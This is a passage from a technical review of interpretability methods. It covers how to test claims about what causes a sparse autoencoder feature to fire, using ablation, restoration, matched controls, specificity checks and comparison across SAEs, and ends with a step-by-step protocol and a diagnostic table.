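| Pythia-70M (4 to 5) | 0.784 | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M (6 to 7) | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, TopK (3 to 4) | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
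| Pythia-70M-deduped, ReLU (3 to 4) | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

For a complete removal, the standard graph is not much better than predicting no change. The gradients were mostly fine, since the margin graph uses the same ones. The margin graph's remaining error comes from the curvature of the transformer block between the two SAEs, and Li proves that the graph would be exact if the block responded linearly.

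This works only if the cutoff is recomputed from the predicted scores. In one test, Li kept the predicted scores of all features but applied the cutoff from before the intervention. Averaged over removals and partial reductions, the median error on the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4 was 0.516, compared with 0.033 when the cutoff was recomputed.

Predicting which features will switch on is also hard. On the same pair, Li compared several ways of picking them, with the number of picks fixed at the number that actually switched on. Picking the features with the largest predicted increase was right only 2.6% of the time, because most of them started too far below the cutoff. Picking those closest to the cutoff was right 43% of the time, and combining the two criteria, as the margin graph does, was right 85% of the time.

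The advantage shrinks when a researcher removes many features together, because the intervention is larger and the gradient is less accurate. On that pair, the margin graph had an error of 0.670 and the standard graph 0.631 when all 16 active features were removed. Integrated gradients with five points, followed by a new selection, had a much lower error of 0.124.

A simpler option is to run the block again. For 48 interventions at one token on an Nvidia A100 GPU, exact recomputation took 2.9 milliseconds and the margin graph took 10.3. The margin graph was still slower at 768 interventions, the largest number timed, but on an Apple M4 processor it became faster at 192. Li recommends recomputing when only the changed activations matter. These timings cover a single block of a very small model, so the comparison may come out differently for a target many layers downstream.

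### Why better feature predictions gave worse output predictions

Li tested whether a more accurate account of the features also predicts the model's behavior better, using subject-verb agreement and the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4. Li altered one layer-3 feature at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct verb changed. Li then inserted different versions of the layer-4 activations into the model, keeping the reconstruction error at its original value, and checked how closely each version reproduced that change.

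| Layer-4 activations inserted | Average error (logits) |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| The same, with random features switched on | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

In the fourth row, even the exact activations did worse than assuming that nothing had happened, so bad predictions of the features are not the main reason for the margin graph's poor result.

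The problem is that the test left out the change in the reconstruction error. When b switches off and c switches on, the SAE's reconstruction loses one whole vector and gains another, even if the model's activation has barely moved. Together, the features that switched on or off typically changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's activation actually changed. In the real run, the reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels the excess.

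If removing a head switches off a TopK feature, the model's activation may hardly have changed, and another feature may now describe nearly the same thing. The head does have a causal effect on the feature, but we may learn little from that about what the model computes.

Tracing effects through features at each layer in turn causes a similar loss. Li predicted an intervention's effect two layers later by converting the change at the middle layer into features. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.996 even with the exact middle activations. Passing the change along in the residual stream without converting it gave an error of 0.053. It is therefore better to keep a long trace in the residual stream and apply the SAE only at the target.

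The cutoff also affects comparisons between SAEs. Li trained several pairs of SAEs from different random starts and expressed the features of one pair as combinations of a second pair's features. This reproduced 85% of an attribution graph, but only 47% when the second pair could use only its own active features. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. An upstream cause missing from a second SAE's graph may therefore still be present in that SAE, just below the cutoff.

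### Different causes for the pre-activation and the activation

The three selection rules respond differently to the same intervention. Suppose the small model's SAE has a second, competing feature with a score of 3.5, and the model has an extra component R that suppresses this competitor but writes nothing that z's encoder reads. The last three columns give the target's activation under each rule.

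| Removed | Target's score | Competitor's score | ReLU | JumpReLU (threshold 4.5) | TopK (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A's direct contribution | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| M | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 5 | 5.2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Under ReLU, ranking causes by their effect on the pre-activation or on the activation gives the same order, as long as the pre-activation stays positive. In the ReLU pair that Li measured, removing an upstream feature pushed some feature across zero in 69% of cases, but these crossings accounted for only 5% of the squared change, because a ReLU feature is close to zero when it switches on or off.

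As in the earlier example with the same threshold, if the researcher records only the JumpReLU activation, losing A's direct contribution looks as important as losing M. R still has no effect.

Under TopK, R is as much a cause of the activation as M, although it contributes nothing to the target's score. Attribution patching on that score would therefore give R an effect of zero, as would calculating direct contributions or ablating R and recording only the score.

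Averaging gradients of the activation still misses the jump at a feature's threshold, because the jump has no gradient. If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 4.5 and its score falls steadily from 5 to 4, the gradient is 1 until the score reaches the threshold and 0 afterwards. Integrated gradients therefore predict that the activation falls by 0.5, when it actually falls by 5. Estimating the score first and then applying the threshold works better. For TopK, this also requires estimating the scores of all the competing features.

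The pre-activation is the better measure of what supplies the evidence for a feature, but the activation is the quantity to record when asking why the feature appears in an SAE's description of one text and not another. With TopK, recording both is useful, along with the cutoff. For F15289 in Gemma 2 2B, these measurements would show how much of the 57% fall after zeroing head 3 was due to the TopK rule.

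## How a claim about a feature's causes is tested

A gradient, a direct contribution or an edge in an attribution graph gives researchers a hypothesis about what makes a feature fire. They usually test it by intervening on the model and checking whether the target feature changes as predicted. But some predictions, including the most obvious ones from an attribution graph, come true almost regardless of how the model works.

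### Predictions that are nearly bound to come true

In the small model, A's direct contribution to z is 1. Suppose we test this by removing A's output while freezing M. The target falls from 5 to 4, as predicted, but no other result was possible, because the contribution is the encoder's weight on u times the amount of u that A wrote, and the experiment subtracts that same product from the target.

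*Circuit Tracing* describes this circularity in its own tests. An edge from one feature to another measures how much the first feature's decoder vectors add to the second's pre-activation when attention patterns are frozen. The tests also freeze attention patterns, and they use constrained patching, which clamps MLP outputs over a range of layers. If the range ends at the layer where the second feature reads the residual stream, the test has to confirm the edge. Confirmation is still nearly certain with other ranges.

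The indirect effects of an intervention test whether a graph is correct. Suppose a graph shows feature P activating Q, Q activating R, and R promoting a word. If we suppress P, Q weakens almost automatically. Whether R also weakens and the word becomes less likely depends on how the model's own MLPs respond to the change in Q, and the graph can misrepresent that response.

One such test used Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. In the graph, one group of features computes the last digit of the sum and another estimates its size. The Anthropic team set the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their original values. The features for "6 + 9" and for sums ending in 5 weakened, while those for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, as expected from the graph. The model then answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. But when the team did the same to the features for 9, the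 model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The experiment supports the division into two pathways, but not an exact account of how the model gets each digit.

The team set features to negative values because setting them to zero often changed the model's answers too little. They suspect the interventions capture the mechanisms only partly. They also usually altered several features at once and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction.

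### How well attribution graphs predict interventions

*Circuit Tracing* also tests larger numbers of features. In one test, the team ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature's activation changed relative to its original value. They compared these changes with the graph's influence score, which adds up all the paths between two features. The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and is 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.72.

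This is good evidence for claims about a feature's causes because the experiment measured a feature's activation. But each intervention covered only the feature's own layer and the next two, with attention patterns frozen, so some of the agreement comes from direct edges that the experiment was almost certain to confirm. A correlation for the indirect effects alone would be more informative. Both quantities also ignore signs, so a pair could count as a success even if the graph showed one feature activating another that it actually suppresses.

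A second test, also on 20 prompts, measured how much each ablation changed the model's next-token predictions. Influence along all paths predicted this change better than the direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. The longer paths therefore seem to carry real information, but this test measured effects only on the model's output.

The team also compared the local replacement model, which the graph describes, with the original model. They made the same change to both, such as altering a feature in an earlier layer, and measured how the activations changed further on. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If c is the cosine similarity and r is the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the real one, then

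normalized error = 1 + r² − 2rc

With c = 0.8, the error can't be lower than 0.36, which it reaches when r = 0.8. An error of 0.4 therefore comes mostly from predicting the wrong direction, and the size of the change must have been roughly right. (This is only approximate, because both figures are averages.)

Over more layers, the direction gradually becomes less accurate and the size can become very inaccurate. A graph that traces a feature back through many layers is therefore better for identifying which components matter than for estimating how much they matter. Larger sets of transcoder features did slightly worse on this test, although they reproduced the model's activations more accurately. This suggests that reconstruction accuracy is not good evidence that a graph has the right mechanism.

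### Why the outcome has to match the claim

Testing a claim about a feature's causes requires measuring the feature, but most of the tests researchers have developed measure the model's output. An effect on one doesn't establish an effect on the other. Removing an attention head can lower the target feature's activation without changing the output, for example if the output doesn't depend on that feature. Removing a head can also change the output because of something else the head writes, while the target feature stays the same.

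Agreement between attribution methods can't replace an intervention. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used three attribution methods to rank SAE features in GPT-2 Small by their importance for judging whether a film review is positive. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but they correlated with the size of measured steering effects at 0.28 at most and did not reliably predict the direction of those effects.

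Part of the gap probably arises because the methods explained the output of a separately trained probe, whereas the interventions measured the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". Three methods can therefore agree about the probe and still be wrong about the model. Similarly, two ways of estimating a target feature's causes can agree because both freeze attention patterns.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, the methods ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, this fell to 52%, hardly better than chance. One likely reason is that there is little to attribute once a feature has switched off. Computing attributions on the text where the feature fires is therefore safer when looking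 for causes.

### Matched controls

An intervention can lower a feature's activation just because it disturbs the model. To control for this, we can compare it with interventions that disturb the model about as much but shouldn't affect the feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested four tasks in Gemma 2 2B with three kinds of SAE. The tasks included copying from a sequence of random words and applying a rule about invented words. For each task, the researchers selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and removed them together at the last token. As controls, they then removed 20 equally large sets of similarly active features.

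Intervening on the selected features reduced accuracy more than intervening on the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, but the margin varied widely. On the rule task, with one SAE, accuracy fell from 100% to 17.9%, compared with 92.1% for the controls. On the copying task with a ReLU SAE, it fell from 100% to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. Without the controls, the researchers could not have known that about 40% of this smaller drop would have occurred with any similarly active features. Because the experiment measured accuracy, the results show what the features do, not what activates them.

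The properties that control features should share with the tested features depend on the claim. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares labeled groups of features from attribution graphs with random groups that have the same number of features in each layer. Liu and Deng tested features that, judging by the weights, should affect where a head in the next layer attends. Each control feature fired at the same token as the tested feature, had a decoder vector within 5% of the tested feature's in length, and had no special connection to any head in that next layer. Liu and Deng measured the change in the head's attention, a quantity inside the model. One could use the same design to measure the change in a target feature's activation.

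Matching for activity is especially important. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether attributions for a single sentence or attributions averaged over many sentences better predicted which ablations would have large effects on that sentence. With their linear probe, the correlations were 0.41 for the single-sentence attributions and −0.27 for the averaged ones. Among features active in the sentence, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29, so the single-sentence attributions' advantage had come from inactive features, whose removal has no effect.

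Good controls for a claim about a head are other heads in the same layer that write vectors of similar length at the same tokens. Batra and colleagues compared the heads that ranked highest for a spatial feature with those that ranked lowest. In their example, the top head attends to the relevant part of the image, while the bottom-ranked heads do not. This comparison shows where the heads attend, but it doesn't measure how much removing each one would lower the feature's activation.

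### Specificity

Matched controls show whether other interventions would have the same effect. It also matters whether the intervention has many other effects. If intervening on a head lowers the target feature by 40%, the head is a less interesting cause when every other active feature also drops by 40%.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured specificity in a toy network where the true features are known. The network compresses 32 inputs into 8 dimensions and learns to represent 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on the compressed activations and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction. Bal then removed the match and calculated

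specificity = fall in the correct output / average change in the other outputs

The median was 134 in a well-trained SAE and 68 in a deliberately poor one. But 2 of 22 close matches in the good SAE and 3 of 18 in the poor one never fired when the true feature was present, so removing them did nothing. The two in the good SAE had cosine similarities above 0.999. Bal also states in the abstract that up to 77% of the close matches in the poor SAE had no effect. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matches had no effect, but Bal identifies only one of those 17 as similar enough to count as close.

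The toy network had stored some pairs of inputs in opposite directions, and the SAE learned a single feature for each pair. The feature's encoder responds to only one of the two inputs. Bal could still make the toy network output the other input by giving the feature a negative activation, but this SAE never produces negative activations itself. So a feature can have the right direction and pass a steering test without ever responding to what it supposedly represents. In any ablation, researchers should therefore record whether the removed feature was active. If it wasn't, finding no effect doesn't show what the feature would do on another text.

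*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applies a similar test to a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Ablating one feature at a time changed the outputs related to that feature's label 23 times as much as other outputs. A companion study had ablated whole attention heads and MLP layers and found no effect on the model's behavior. Both results are possible because many components can write to the same residual-stream feature.

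In language models, large components are often not specific to one task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the circuits behind six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions, in five models. They measured accuracy on each task after ablating its own circuit and after ablating the other tasks' circuits. When the circuits consisted of heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the others did on average. For circuits of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Circuits of SAE features, tested only in Gemma 2 2B, were about as specific as those of neurons.

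For most tasks, ablating the circuits of heads and MLPs did clearly more damage than ablating random sets with the same number of heads and MLPs. But in Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. A component can therefore pass a matched-control test just because the model needs it for everything. Zero-ablating such an MLP might well lower the activation of almost any target feature. To check for this, one can measure how much the same ablation lowers other features that are active at the same tokens.

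### Consistency across examples

A cause found on one prompt may not be the cause on another. To measure this, Li and Subramani listed the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores for each of 1,000 examples per task. They defined the task's circuit as the components in at least half of these lists. Typically, 88.6% of an example's heads and MLPs belonged to the task's circuit, but only 3.9% of its neurons did. SAE features were only slightly more consistent than neurons.

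This suggests a trade-off in looking for a feature's causes. A list of upstream heads and MLPs will probably hold on other texts, but it may fit many other targets equally well. Upstream features are more likely to be specific to the target, though the list may change from text to text. Such a change isn't always a failure, because a feature can fire for different reasons in different places. However, Li and Subramani compared attribution scores for tasks, and nobody knows whether the same percentages apply to the causes of a single feature.

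They also repeated the search with a second attribution method. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs shared only 23% of their combined components. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with the first method, shared 56%. The choice of method therefore affected the answer more than the choice of task did, which is a strong reason to confirm a ranking by ablation.

A feature that is consistently activated by the same components can still affect the output differently across contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's next-token scores. The changes rarely pointed in the same direction, especially for features involved in copying, where the word to be copied differs each time. If an experimenter measured only one word's score, a head that reliably activates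 a copying feature could look unreliable.

### Another SAE of the same layer

A claim about a feature also depends on the SAE that defines the feature. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* pairs features from two SAEs by the similarity of their directions, then reports how often the two features in a pair have the same effect when ablated. It uses DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Each ablation changes the model's output, and a pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most 25% of the squared size of the first.

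In three settings with 2,560 pairs each, 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs passed. None passed when the partners were shuffled. In the setting where 12% passed, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder vectors were both fairly similar. Replacing the partner with a weighted combination of features raised the number of passes only slightly, for example from 1,790 to 1,852, so split features explain few of the failures.

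A check that takes less compute works nearly as well. It compares what the two features add to the activations at their own layer, without running the later layers, and it mispredicted the result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs. All of these numbers were measured at the output of image models, so the rates for language models could be quite different.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives another reason to use a second SAE. Automatic labels can score highly even for SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The features of those SAEs did not recur when SAE training started from a different random seed, so comparing SAEs across seeds revealed a problem that the label scores did not.

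Testing the claim that a head drives a feature on a second SAE takes little compute, because the head belongs to the model and only the target feature belongs to the SAE. One can save the residual stream with and without the head, then encode both versions with the second SAE, without running another ablation. It is best to compare pre-activations, since Li found that many features missing from a second SAE's graph are just below its cutoff.

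### Whether the listed causes are enough

A list of causes can contain only real ones and still explain little. *Circuit Tracing* tests for this by replacing all the MLPs in its 18-layer research model with transcoder features and leaving out the reconstruction errors. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text.

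To test smaller circuits, researchers keep the circuit and replace everything else in the model with averages. Marks and colleagues' larger verb-agreement circuits did well on this test. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the circuits they interpreted were smaller and scored 0.21, where 1 is the whole model's performance. The interpreted circuits therefore accounted for about a fifth of the behavior. Both tests use the model's output, and neither shows that the edges leading into any particular feature are complete.

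In a post on LessWrong, David describes an attempt to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 Small with Marks and colleagues' method. For each of five prompts, the project identified the feature that contributed most to the prediction and looked at which words it promoted. Only two of the five features matched the model's top prediction. One promoted closing parentheses after "Copyright (C", and the other "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Make America Great", the top feature promoted capitalized transition words rather than "Again".

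The edges into the two successful features did not help explain them. For each one, David lists three strong upstream features, two with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear ones appear on both lists even though the two targets are unrelated, so the edges don't seem specific to their targets. David concludes that SAE features from separate layers can't form a full explanation and that features spanning several layers are probably necessary.

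That may be right, but the evidence is thin. There were only five prompts, the edges were gradient estimates, and the judgment rested on whether a person could make sense of the features. An upstream feature with no obvious meaning can still be a cause. Nobody tested whether the listed features were enough to activate the target, which would have meant keeping them and replacing the rest.

### Restoration

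Restoration, the reverse of ablation, already appeared in Chen and colleagues' search for redundant connections. For a target feature, it means taking a component's output from a run where the feature fires and putting it into a run where it doesn't. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this denoising, and uses "noising" for the opposite direction, which is the same as resample ablation. Ablation shows what breaks the target, and restoration shows what is enough to bring it back. For a target with pre-activation p,

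recovery = (p after restoring − p without the feature) / (p with the feature − p without it)

In the small model, suppose z has a JumpReLU threshold of 4.8. It fires on texts with u = 2, where its score is 5, but not on texts with u = 1, where its score is 2.5. The table shows what happens when we put outputs from a text with u = 2 into a text with u = 1.

| Output restored | Score of z | Recovery | Does z fire? |
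|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 0% | No |
| A, with M frozen | 3 | 20% | No |
| A, with M recomputed | 5 | 100% | Yes |
| M | 4.5 | 80% | No |
| w | 2.5 | 0% | No |

M recovers most of the score but doesn't make the feature fire. Restoring w changes nothing because w is 3 on both texts, although z can't fire without w.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the same formula to the score of the correct answer in Mamba-130M, a language model without attention. The experiment restored one late layer's output at the token where the model gives its answer and left every other token as it was in the altered text. This recovered 97.5% of the difference on one task and 98.4% on another. *Refit the Probe* stresses that this result doesn't show that the restored state was necessary.

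High recovery at a late layer is also unsurprising, because nearly all the information for the answer has to pass through that layer. In the extreme case, restoring the entire residual stream where the SAE reads it would always give 100% recovery of a target feature. That test would be as circular as confirming a direct edge, and less informative than restoring a single head.

Ablation and restoration can disagree even when both are done correctly. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the effect of restoring a component depends on how much its output differs between the two texts, while the effect of ablating it depends on its output on one of them. The size of one effect therefore puts no limit on the size of the other. For w, the output is 3 on both texts, so the difference is 0 and ablation finds a cause that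 restoration misses. The opposite happens with the redundant heads G and H, where restoration finds a cause that ablation misses.

### A protocol for "head H drives feature f"

The following steps combine these tests. They all measure f itself, preferably both its pre-activation and its activation.

1. State the contrast. Choose texts where f fires and matched texts where it doesn't, and say at which tokens. Set some pairs aside before looking for heads, because the head with the largest effect among hundreds will usually look better than it is.
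2. Measure H's direct effect, with everything after it frozen, and its total effect, with everything recomputed. If they differ, freeze the later attention patterns and MLPs separately to find the route.
3. Use two replacement values: zero, and H's output on the matched text.
4. Ablate other heads in the same layer with outputs of similar length, and measure how much ablating H affects other features that are active at the same tokens.
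5. Ablate H together with suspected backups. Then restore H's output alone in the matched texts where f doesn't fire.
6. Repeat the main measurements on the texts set aside, and encode the same activations with a second SAE.

The results will often disagree, and most disagreements have a likely explanation.

| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The direct effect is small and the total effect is large | H acts through later components, which the claim should name |
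| The direct effect is large and the total effect is small | Later components compensate, or H also lowers f by another route |
| The pre-activation hardly changes but f switches off | f was close to its threshold, or a competing feature overtook it |
| Zero lowers f but the matched text's output doesn't | H supplies a constant that f needs, as head 3 seems to do for F15289 |
| The matched text's output lowers f but zero doesn't | H suppresses f on the matched text and does little where f fires |
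| Control heads lower f just as much | The effect comes from disturbing the layer, or several heads do the same job |
| Other features fall as much as f | H supplies something that many features need |
| Ablating H does nothing, but ablating it with other heads lowers f much more than ablating those heads alone | H has a backup, or another head duplicates it |
| Ablating H lowers f, but restoring it doesn't raise f | f also needs another input that is missing from the matched text |
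| Restoring H raises f, but ablating it doesn't lower f | H is enough to activate f but is redundant where f normally fires |
| The effect disappears on new texts | The first result was partly luck, or f has different causes on different texts |
| f falls but its counterpart in the second SAE doesn't | The effect depends on how the first SAE divides up the activation |
| f falls but the model's answer doesn't change | H drives f, but the answer doesn't depend on f or later components compensate |

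Several of these patterns can occur together and hide one another. In the small model with the backup head B, A has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of only 2, so A looks like a minor cause until B is removed too.
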